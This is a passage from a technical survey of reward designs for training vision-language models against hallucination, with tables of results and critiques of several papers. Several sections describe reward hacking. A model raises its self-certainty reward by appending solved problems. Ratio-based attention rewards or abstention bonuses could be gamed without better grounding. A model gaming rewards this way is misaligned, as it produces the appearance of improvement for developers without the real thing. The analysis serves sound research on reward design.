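| CPPO | 3B | 28.8 | 37.8 (GRPO) | 40.0 |
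| CPPO | 7B | 42.3 | 46.7 (GRPO) | 48.2 |
| PGPO | 3B | 27.3 | 43.8 (DAPO) | 46.0 |
| PGPO | 7B | 36.0 | 52.7 (DAPO) | 54.7 |
| PRPO | 3B | 30.7 | 49.7 (DAPO) | 54.0 |
| PRPO | 7B | 41.4 | 50.6 (DAPO) | 62.5 |

The headline gains are relative to the untrained model. Huang and colleagues, for example, report a gain of 19.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but DAPO and the answer key account for 16.7 of those points. The token signal typically adds one to three points. Extra computing time does not explain PGPO's gain. The second pass made training about 10% longer, but giving DAPO the same extra time raised its average by only 0.1 points.

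PRPO's 12-point gain at 7B is the outlier, and a weak baseline probably explains most of it. Its DAPO baseline scored 55.6% on MathVerse, while the VPPO and PGPO papers report 68.3% and 68.0% for DAPO on the same model. Ye and colleagues saw DAPO collapse late in training at this size and used a checkpoint from before the collapse. Huang and colleagues added a penalty to prevent it. The DAPO run in the PRPO paper may also have collapsed.

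VPPO is a better comparison for PRPO. In the PRPO paper's table, PRPO leads VPPO by 1.7 points at 7B and 1.9 at 3B. The 7B lead shrinks to half a point, 60.2% to 59.7%, when the VPPO paper's original figures are averaged over the six benchmarks that both papers use.

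## The model's own confidence and judgement as reward

VPPO, PGPO and PRPO use an answer key to decide which answers are right. A model can also supply part of that judgement itself by scoring a sentence with its own probabilities, checking whether its description of an image is enough to answer a question, or stating how confident it is. Most of these rewards still need known answers or a second model. Researchers have tested confidence as the only reward in text-only models, where accuracy rises at first and often falls later.

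### Sentence probability corrected by CLIP

Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), an early method of this kind, combines a model's own probabilities with the score of a separate model. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 write answers one sentence at a time and scored each candidate sentence $s$ in two ways:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_t \pi(s_t \mid v, x, s_{<t}), \qquad R_I(s) = \max\big(0,\; 100\cos(f_I(v), f_T(s))\big)$$

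$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is the probability LLaVA assigns to a sentence, given the text already written. $R_I$ is the similarity between the sentence and the picture, calculated from the outputs of CLIP's image encoder $f_I$ and text encoder $f_T$. The search extends the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences and adds up the scores in each answer. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on the same set of about 13,000 prompts.

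CSR needs the CLIP score because sentence probability alone favours the language prior. The log-probability of a sentence splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(s \mid v, x) = \log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \frac{\pi(s \mid v, x)}{\pi(s \mid x)}$$

The first part is how likely the sentence is without the image, and the second is how much the image changes that. Suppose a photograph shows a laptop and a cactus on a desk. Without the image, "A mug stands beside the laptop" has a log-probability of −12 and "A cactus stands beside the laptop" has −17. If the image lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 3, the totals are −13 and −14. The mug sentence is still more likely, even though the image lowered its probability.

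The published formula leaves the balance between the two scores unclear. A 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.8 per token has an $R_T$ of about 0.01, while a cosine of 0.25 gives an $R_I$ of 25. The CLIP score would then determine almost every comparison unless $\lambda$ were tiny. The experiments show that the probability score matters a lot, so the code probably rescales the scores. Neither score can be negative, so every extra sentence adds to an answer's total, which favours longer answers.

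The table compares CSR with self-rewarding, an earlier text-only method in which the model grades its own answers. Zhou and colleagues applied that method to LLaVA without a CLIP score.

| Model | Training | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 48.8 | 14.9 | 63.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Self-rewarding | 24.0 | 6.7 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CSR | 21.0 | 6.0 | 71.1 |
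| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 48.3 | 14.1 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Self-rewarding | 37.0 | 8.8 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CSR | 28.0 | 7.3 | 74.7 |

CSR lowered CHAIRs by 27.8 points for the smaller model, and self-rewarding alone lowered it by 24.8. For the larger model, the reductions were 20.3 points with CSR and 11.3 with self-rewarding alone. The results table has no coverage score, so shorter or vaguer captions could explain part of these reductions.

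Zhou and colleagues also ran CSR with each score separately. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.6 across all benchmarks before training, 68.5 with sentence probability alone, 67.5 with CLIP alone and 72.4 with both. The corresponding averages for the 13-billion-parameter model were 68.1, 68.1, 69.2 and 72.0, so sentence probability alone did not improve the larger model's average. Combining the scores worked much better than using either alone, perhaps because CLIP gives higher scores to sentences that name what is in the picture, while sentence probability keeps them fluent and relevant to the prompt.

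CLIP's scores are only partly independent of LLaVA, because Zhou and colleagues chose a version of CLIP whose image encoder matches LLaVA's, so the two may miss the same details. Over the three rounds, the CLIP scores of the preferred and rejected answers moved closer together. The researchers think this makes the training data harder and therefore more useful, but it could also mean that the worse answer is marked as preferred in more of the pairs.

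### Answering from a description without the image

A model can judge its own text more directly, as OmniLMM did in the *RLAIF-V* experiment. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, in which the model has to use its description in place of the image.

In a first pass, the model sees the image and the question and writes a description $c$, some reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question $q$ and the description. If its new answer $\hat{a}$ matches the known answer $a^*$, the description earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0:

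$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} = a^*], \qquad \hat{a} = f_\theta(c, q)$$

Suppose the question is how many bars in a chart are higher than 50. The description "Four bars with heights of 20, 55, 60 and 35" gives enough information to answer it, but "A bar chart with four bars" does not. The answer from the first pass gets a separate reward if it is correct, and both passes get a small reward for following the required format.

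Vision-SR1 keeps the two rewards separate and calculates an advantage for each. If it added them, a correct answer with an inadequate description would earn the same total as a wrong answer with an adequate one, so the reward would not distinguish between the two failures.

However, the published loss does not fully fit this purpose. It applies the visual advantage to the tokens of the second pass, which contains the reasoning and answer written without the image. If implemented as written, the visual reward would teach the model to reason from a description but would never directly reinforce the description itself. The code may assign the rewards differently.

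Vision-SR1 is "self-rewarding" only in the sense that it uses no second model. It needs no human descriptions of the images, but both rewards depend on known answers, which Li and colleagues took from 24 existing datasets with about 47,000 questions in total. Like the caption reward of Pan and colleagues, it can leave invented objects unpunished and can reward an empty description when the questions are easy. Unlike that reward, it also lets the model write the answer into the description and copy it out in the second pass.

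The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks and accuracy on HallusionBench, one of the seven. "Answer reward" means reinforcement learning on the same data without the second pass.

| Model | Average: untrained | Answer reward | Vision-SR1 | HallusionBench: untrained | Answer reward | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
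| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

The answer key produces most of the gain for the two Qwen models, and the second pass adds 0.9 to 2.3 points on HallusionBench. The smallest model's 40-point gain probably has little to do with vision. HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions, so the untrained model's score of 27.1% is far below chance and suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form.

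Li and colleagues also measured how often a model gives a correct answer after an inadequate description, which they call the language shortcut rate. Gemini-2.5-flash judged whether each description contained enough to answer the question. They report that the second-pass reward lowered the average rate from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. But a plain average of their seven benchmark figures shows a drop from 9.1% to 8.4% for the smaller model and no change from 8.7% for the larger one. On HallusionBench, the rate rose for the smaller model and fell for the larger. The reward improves accuracy a little, but there is only weak evidence that it does so by reducing guesswork.

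### Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

A different approach asks the model to state its confidence and rewards it for being right about how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

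$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Researchers usually use the negative Brier score, $-(c-a)^2$, as the training reward, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is lowest at $c = p$. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the expected reward. For example, when the chance of being right is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Computing this reward requires knowing whether the answer was right.

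### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, split the confidence in two, since a wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about a correct reading. The model writes a description and a visual confidence $c_v$, then its reasoning and a reasoning confidence $c_r$, and finally the answer. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

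$$\Phi = \frac{2 c_v c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

With 0.9 for vision and 0.3 for reasoning, $\Phi$ is 0.45 and the ordinary average is 0.6, so one weak step lowers $\Phi$ more than it lowers the average.

The answer key can train $\Phi$, but the training data has no labels for whether a description is accurate. VL-Calibration fills this gap with an internal signal. It takes the average visual dependence $D$ of the description's tokens, with 80% of the image masked for the comparison, and the average entropy $H$ of the token probabilities with the true image. The visual certainty of a description is

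$$S = \log(D + \epsilon) - \log(H + \epsilon)$$

A description scores high if it depends on the image and the model is sure of its words. The method then standardises $S$ within each training batch and passes it through a logistic function, which gives a target $\tilde{S}$ between 0 and 1. With weights on each term left out, the reward is

$$R = a - (\Phi - a)^2 - (c_v - \tilde{S})^2$$

Only the last term is wholly internal. Its target is relative to the batch, so an average description always gets 0.5, even if nearly every description is accurate. Visual confidence in this method is therefore closer to a ranking than to a probability that the model saw correctly. With a visual confidence of 0.5, $\Phi$ cannot exceed 0.67, so the second and third terms conflict when the model is usually right.

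Xiao and colleagues tested the signal by having Qwen3-VL-4B caption 1,500 images and asking Gemini-3-pro-preview whether each caption was correct. Visual certainty separated correct from incorrect captions with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the other uncertainty measures they tried. This is useful but well below what self-asking achieves on single objects.

VL-Calibration also uses visual certainty to adjust the penalty on individual description tokens when an answer does worse than its group. The penalty grows by up to 10% for the least certain tokens and shrinks by up to 10% for the most certain. VPPO does roughly the opposite. If the model confidently misreads 50° as 60° and the misreading depends on the image, VPPO concentrates the penalty on "60", while VL-Calibration reduces it.

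The researchers trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on thirteen benchmarks. For comparison, they adapted RLCR, a text-only method that rewards correct answers and a single calibrated confidence score.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.6 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, answer key only | 70.1 | 0.164 |
| With visual certainty | 71.5 | 0.121 |
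| With visual certainty and token adjustment | 72.7 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for two confidences makes no difference unless the internal signal supervises one of them. The token adjustment then improves results by a surprising amount, although it changes only some penalties, and by at most 10%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 76.1% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.401 to 0.071.

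A test with missing images shows more directly that the training makes confidence depend on the image. Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, which made the problems unanswerable. The untrained model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70. With RLCR it fell from 0.94 to 0.53, and with VL-Calibration from 0.83 to 0.22. But a missing diagram is an easier case than a picture that lacks only the object the model expects. The thirteen benchmarks all test question answering and reasoning, so they do not show whether the trained model invents fewer objects in captions.

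### SAVOR and the second look

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, do measure hallucination in captions. Their model states a confidence for its whole answer and for each phrase that someone could check against the image. It first learns the format from 50,000 examples, with phrase confidences estimated partly from how consistently five sampled answers support each phrase. Reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts follows, with eight answers per prompt and the reward

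$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{cal}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{abs}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{span}} - 0.05\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The accuracy reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ uses known answers for questions. For descriptions, it uses a score based on CHAIR and the AMBER benchmark's F1, so the method trains on the same kind of measure that it later reports, although Ding and colleagues kept the test images out of training. The phrase reward is

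$$R_{\text{span}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m - v_m)^2$$

where $c_m$ is the confidence in phrase $m$ and $v_m$ is 1 if object labels, text recognition or simple grounding rules confirm it. This penalises a confident mention of an absent object, but the evidence comes from outside the model.

The abstention reward $R_{\text{abs}}$ applies when the model answers "I am not sure." It is +0.5 if fewer than 40% of the eight answers are correct and −0.3 otherwise. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states exactly that confidence, the accuracy and calibration rewards add up to $p^2$ on average. At $p = 0.3$ this is 0.09, less than the weighted reward of 0.25 for abstaining, so the model gets more reward for abstaining on hard questions. At $p = 0.6$ a guess gets 0.36 on average, while the weighted reward for abstaining is −0.15.

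The calibration reward has two parts:

$$R_{\text{cal}} = -(c - a)^2 + 0.5\,(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{previous group}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{group}})$$

The second part should have no effect as written, because it is the same for all eight answers in a group and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Yet Ding and colleagues report that removing it raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.139. Either the code calculates the bonus or the advantages differently from the paper's description, or something else in training caused the increase.

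After training, SAVOR uses the stated confidence to decide whether to look again:

1. If the confidence is at least 0.5, the model returns its answer.
2. If it is lower, SAVOR finds the smallest box that covers the most attended region and contains at least 10% of the attention to the image. It crops and enlarges that box, and the model answers again.
3. If the new confidence is at least 0.5, the model returns the second answer. Otherwise it abstains.

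This second look happened on 14.2% of prompts and made responses 16.5% slower on average.

| Model | Training | AMBER CHAIR | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | None | 18.2 | 85.2 | 3.65 | 0.175 |
| InternVL3-8B | GRPO | 8.3 | 90.9 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
| InternVL3-8B | SAVOR without second look | – | 90.5 | 4.62 | 0.085 |
| InternVL3-8B | SAVOR | 6.2 | 92.4 | 4.85 | 0.085 |
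| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 16.4 | 86.5 | 3.82 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO | 7.2 | 92.1 | 4.72 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SAVOR | 5.1 | 93.6 | 5.05 | 0.078 |

On InternVL3-8B, CHAIR fell by 12 points, and ordinary GRPO accounts for 9.9 of them. GRPO also made calibration worse, because a reward for correctness alone does not discourage confident mistakes. SAVOR corrects this. When the model's stated confidence was used to detect hallucinations on the hardest part of POPE, its AUROC was 0.645 before training, 0.588 after GRPO and 0.864 after SAVOR.

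Most of SAVOR's advantage over ordinary GRPO on POPE and MMHal-Bench comes from the second look, which crops the image after training. Without it, the two methods score about the same on both benchmarks. Removing the calibration reward while keeping the second look raises ECE to 0.268 but leaves POPE at 91.8 and MMHal-Bench at 4.82. The calibration reward therefore makes the model's confidence more reliable but has little effect on how often it hallucinates.

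It is also odd that the second look helps on POPE, which asks yes/no questions. A calibrated model that chooses the more likely of two answers should never have a confidence below 0.5, so the crop should rarely happen.

Abstention may account for some of the MMHal-Bench result, since removing the reward for abstaining lowered the score to 4.35, and evasive answers can score well on that benchmark. The AMBER results include no coverage score, and the baseline CHAIR is unusually high, at more than twice what other papers report for the much older LLaVA-1.5-7B. The baseline model may write longer captions, and part of the improvement could come from captions becoming shorter after training.

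### Confidence as the only reward

The rewards described so far differ in how much they need from outside the model:

| Reward | Known answers or labels | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| CSR, sentence probability | No | No |
| CSR, image match | No | CLIP |
| Vision-SR1, answer from the description | Yes | No |
| VL-Calibration, overall confidence | Yes | No |
| VL-Calibration, visual certainty | No | No |
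| SAVOR, answer confidence and abstention | Yes | No |
| SAVOR, phrase confidence | Yes, partly from automatic tools | Possibly, for text recognition |

Two of these rewards are wholly internal, while CSR and VL-Calibration each combine an internal signal with an external one. Text-only experiments show what can happen when the reward has no external signal.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the answer key in GRPO with self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, compares the model's next-token probabilities $p$ with a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and averages over the answer:

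$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

With a vocabulary of two words, the score is 0 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.22 for 0.8 and 0.2, and 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01. Swapping the two words' probabilities does not change the score, so the score contains no direct information about which word is right.

The researchers trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

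| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO with the most common sampled answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor nearly matched training with an answer key on the two mathematics benchmarks and beat it on the two programming benchmarks, which the training data did not cover. Some of this kind of improvement comes from the model learning to respond properly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it wrote repetitive nonsense, and Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%.

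How the reward enters training makes a large difference. Intuitor treats self-certainty as a fixed number that ranks sampled answers. When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the loss, performance collapsed. A likely reason is that the model can then directly sharpen its probabilities at every position, whatever the text. Self-certainty grows without limit as the probability of any word approaches zero.

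Performance also collapsed when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the score. After about 100 updates, the trained model began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This easy text raised the average certainty, but accuracy fell sharply. Scoring with the current model prevented this. A captioning model could similarly raise its average confidence by adding safe sentences such as "The scene is lively," without describing anything more.

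### The rise and fall of accuracy

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on the same 7,500 problems with three confidence rewards: self-certainty, low entropy, and the average log-probability of the answer. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. A few runs collapsed completely. Only a model with extensive mathematical training kept improving.

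An analysis of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH500 explains the early rise. The table counts correct answers, with and without the required format.

| Updates | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

By update 20, the model had 28 more correct answers in the right format but two fewer correct answers overall, so it had learned to format its answers properly without reasoning any better. By update 40, it solved 30 fewer problems than at the start. (The paper gives 235 correct answers at that point, but its breakdown adds up to 261.) Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, had become less than half as common.

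Intuitor's results show the same pattern to a small degree. After ten updates, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH, slightly above its final scores of 79.2% and 61.2%. When training used known answers instead, accuracy kept rising after that point. Intuitor's programming accuracy also rose later in training, so a model can still improve at one skill after peaking early at another.

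### How training entrenches confident errors

The formula for the optimal policy shows why these rewards first help and then harm. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that the frozen reference model gives to an answer. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Training raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference model gives "fork" 0.6 and "spoon" 0.4, then "fork" rises to 0.69 at $\beta = 1$ and to 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$. The order of the answers never changes. Sampled answers therefore become more accurate if the picture shows a fork, but if it shows a spoon, an error that the model made 60% of the time becomes nearly certain.

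When the current model supplies the score, as in Intuitor, the optimum for this log-probability reward is more extreme. For any $\beta$ below 1, all the probability goes to the answer that was most likely under the reference model. Updating the scorer stops the model from raising its score by adding an extra solved problem, but it does not stop this sharpening. Real training averages over tokens and stops long before the optimum, so an early gain is still possible.

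Sharpening also makes rare the alternative answers that training would need to correct a mistake. If the probability of "spoon" is 0.4, a set of eight samples includes it at least once 98% of the time, but this falls to 8% if the probability is 0.01. Training that switched to an answer key at that stage would rarely have a correct answer to reward.

### What applies to images

This mechanism is not specific to text, and it may be worse with images because the language prior repeatedly produces the same kind of confident error. A confidence reward would help when the prior agrees with the image and do harm when the two conflict. In VIB-Probe's comparisons, average token probability barely beat guessing on captions, which suggests that the signal would also be weak.

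Vision-language models may also gain less from the early phase. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards did little for instruction-tuned models with low entropy. They blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of about 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below barely changed. The models in most hallucination experiments, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, are already instruction-tuned.

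CSR's run with sentence probability alone is the closest of these experiments to a test on images. It did not collapse in three rounds of DPO, but the smaller model gained only 1.9 points on average and the larger one almost nothing. IRIS also got worse at general tasks in its third round, though the cause may be different.

VL-Calibration shows the clearest sign of collapse in a vision-language model, even though its reward includes an answer key. When Xiao and colleagues based visual certainty on entropy alone, the model's entropy tended to collapse, and average accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 70.1% without visual certainty. With visual dependence alone, accuracy was 70.9%, but entropy risked growing out of control. The reward probably has these effects because it is highest when the target matches the model's stated confidence. If the model usually states high confidence, descriptions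 with a high target receive more reward, so training increases whatever the target measures.

Combining the two signals gave 71.5% and more stable training, since an answer must be certain and also depend strongly on the image to score well. A misreading that meets both conditions, such as one caused by a spoon's misleading handle, still scores high. In VL-Calibration, only checking against the answer key can catch such an error, and only when it changes the final answer.

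## Attention and hidden states as reward

Researchers have built rewards from attention weights and hidden states, which come from earlier in a model's computation than token probabilities and stated confidence. Attention rewards raise accuracy on visual reasoning, but there is little evidence that they reduce hallucination, partly because a model can attend to the right part of an image and still misread it. Two text-only studies give a better idea of how useful hidden states can be as a reward.

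### From attention weights to a number

When a model computes its next word, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the image tokens, the prompt and the text so far. The head's visual attention share is the sum of its weights on the image tokens. If there are five image tokens and each gets 0.02, the share is 0.10.

A trainer can average the share of attention on the image over the words of each sampled answer and use the result as a reward in GRPO. However, GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number, so it makes the text of high-scoring answers more likely but does not directly increase the attention weights. A model could therefore get a higher reward by writing the kind of sentence during which it already attends to the image, without attending to it more at any given word. To train the attention weights directly, a method has to include them in the loss.

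### Attention at moments of uncertainty

In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) first sampled long answers to questions from two benchmarks to see when visual reasoning goes wrong. Over 70% of the errors came right after a turning point such as "however" or "therefore", where the model's prediction of the next word was uncertain. Attention to the image was weak at these points. The gap between accurate and hallucinated words was widest in layers 11 to 20. Prompting the model to reflect corrected the error in only 8 of 72 cases.

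Their training method, V-STAR, includes a hierarchical visual attention reward with a local and a global part. Let $\bar S_t$ be the visual attention share at word $t$, averaged over the heads in layers 11 to 20. At each word where the entropy of the next-word probabilities exceeds a threshold, the local reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.4 & \text{if } \bar S_t \ge \tau_{\text{high}} \\ 0.2 & \text{if } \tau_{\text{mid}} \le \bar S_t < \tau_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

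V-STAR averages $r_t$ over the uncertain words. The global part covers the whole answer and all layers:

$$R_{\text{global}} = w \cdot \max(0,\; \bar S_{\text{all}} - \mu)$$

Here $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ is the average share, $\mu$ is a target level and $w$ is a weight. If an answer has ten uncertain words, with four above the upper threshold and three between the two thresholds, its local reward is $(4 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2)/10 = 0.22$. A correct answer receives up to 1 more.

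Under this formula, an answer with no uncertain words gets a local reward of 0, while an answer with one uncertain word and high attention gets the full 0.4, so training could favour answers with at least one uncertain word. Wrong answers can also earn the attention reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, that reward can determine which of them becomes more likely.

V-STAR also trains the model to check its answers. After some answers, it inserts an instruction to reflect, lets the model continue, and deletes the instruction from the training text. It then fine-tunes the model on the results that end in a correct answer. It gives a further reward of 0.4 to reflections that contain one to three markers such as "Wait" and are followed by enough attention to the image.

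Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40,000 examples with captions and reasoning written by other models. With greedy decoding, accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions about objects rose from 81.4% to 88.6% on the random split and from 82.3% to 86.9% on the adversarial split, which asks about misleading objects. The table shows what each part of the method adds. The table includes only one hallucination benchmark, MMHal-Bench, which the paper calls MMHalu.

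| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMEval-Pro | Geometry3K | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 70.6 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Answer reward | 3.81 | 71.3 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| Attention reward | 3.92 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Reflection | 3.99 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| Attention and reflection | 4.12 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 72.6 |

In V-STAR, the answer reward alone accounts for half of the improvement on MMHal-Bench. The attention run scores only 0.11 higher than the run with the answer reward alone on this 96-question benchmark, although it leads by almost five points on Geometry3K. Removing the attention reward from the full method lowers the MMHal-Bench score from 4.12 to 3.99, but even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding attention, because the remaining reflection reward has its own attention threshold. None of V-STAR's benchmarks counts invented objects in captions or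 measures coverage.

### Attention to the region with the answer

V-STAR counts attention to any part of the image. Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, reward attention to the region that a question is about. They take the 30% of words in an answer with the highest entropy and read the attention weights in the last layer. If $a$ is the average weight per image token inside the region and $v$ is the average per token over the whole image, the reward is

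$$r = \tanh\!\left(\log\frac{a + \varepsilon}{v + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The reward is 0 when the region gets no more attention per token than the rest, 0.6 when it gets twice the average and 0.8 when it gets three times. Only the pattern of attention within the image matters. A model that moved most of its attention from the image to the text would keep its reward as long as the pattern stayed the same.

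The method needs annotated images. Ou and colleagues used about 16,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs with labelled objects, and about 4,000 questions about charts and similar images. They matched the object named in each question and answer to its box in the image. The reward does not depend on whether the model's answer is right, but they used the known answers to help define the region it measures.

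The table gives average accuracy over nine visual reasoning benchmarks. All the training runs also include a small reward for following the answer format.

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| Correct answers | 60.9 | 53.3 |
| Attention to the region | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Both | 64.3 | 54.1 |
| Attention to the region, at every word | 60.5 | 52.7 |

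The attention reward beat the answer reward by three points on Qwen3-VL-8B and by half a point on InternVL3.5-8B, though the smaller difference could easily be chance. When Ou and colleagues applied the attention reward to every word, both models did slightly worse than with the answer reward, so the benefit depends on which words the reward is applied to.

The paper's main results list the trained Qwen model at 65.7, not 64.0, although the description of the reward is the same. The InternVL figure is identical in both places. If the two Qwen figures come from separate runs, variation between runs could be more than half as large as the advantage over the answer reward. None of the nine benchmarks is a standard hallucination test, so the results show better question answering but not whether the model invents fewer objects.

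### Rewarding attention only in correct answers

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a two-stage method. Both stages use boxes around the parts of the image that matter for a question. Gemini-3-Flash drew these boxes given the image, the question and the correct answer.

The first stage trains the attention weights directly. Before the model reasons, it processes a special focus token. If $s$ is the share of that token's attention that falls inside the boxes, the loss for each head in the last four layers is

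$$\mathcal{L} = -0.8 \log s - 0.2 \log(1 - s)$$

This is lowest at $s = 0.8$. The training adds it to the usual loss on the answer text, with a weight of 0.1.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The trainer hides the boxed regions and measures how much each word's next-token probabilities change, using the KL divergence that other methods use for visual dependence. It then compares the average attention to the image at the most dependent words, $a^{\text{vd}}$, with the average at all other words, $a^{\text{nonvd}}$:

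$$g = \frac{a^{\text{vd}}}{a^{\text{nonvd}} + \epsilon}, \qquad r^{\text{attn}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g > 2 \text{ and the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method normalises this reward and the answer reward separately within each group, then adds 0.3 times the attention advantage to the answer advantage for the 7-billion-parameter model. If four of eight answers are correct and two of those four pass the attention threshold, the combined advantages are about +1.52 for the two that pass, +0.83 for the other two correct answers and −1.17 for the wrong ones. Unlike in V-STAR, attention cannot make up for a wrong answer.

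Because $g$ is a ratio, the model can increase it by lowering attention to the image at words that don't depend on it, while raising attention everywhere does not help. If the image-dependent words give 8% of their attention to the image and the others give 5%, $g$ is 1.6. If the others drop to 3%, $g$ rises to about 2.7 and the answer earns the reward, although the model attends to the image no more than before at the image-dependent words.

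The first training stage used 6,000 examples and the second used 13,200. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent, both averaged over seven benchmarks and on HallusionBench alone, the one most closely related to hallucination.

| Training | Average | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| GRPO with the answer reward | 47.9 | 69.3 |
| VPPO | 49.5 | 70.8 |
| First stage, then GRPO | 49.2 | 69.6 |
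| Both stages (*Faithful-MR1*) | 51.3 | 69.8 |

The attention reward adds 2.1 points to the average, mostly from mathematics. It adds only 0.2 points on HallusionBench, where VPPO scores higher. On the 3-billion-parameter model, giving the reward a weight of 0.1 improved consistency across different versions of the same problem, while a weight of 1 made consistency worse than using no attention reward.

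### Does attention show grounding?

The information a model draws from the image through attention can be wrong or go unused. If the image encoder has represented a spoon as something like a fork, more attention to the spoon passes on more of the mistake. A head also multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little, and later layers may not use what does get through. Gu and colleagues' "USB" example, a hallucinated word with high attention to the image, is one such case.

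Some attention may be unrelated to content, because models tend to concentrate it on a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as punctuation. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Shukla and Kira (2026) argue in *SAGE* that the image regions a model attends to when it generates a word did not necessarily cause that word. They therefore compare the attention map with one from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how sensitive a word's score is to each part of the image. Their method changes attention during generation, without training.

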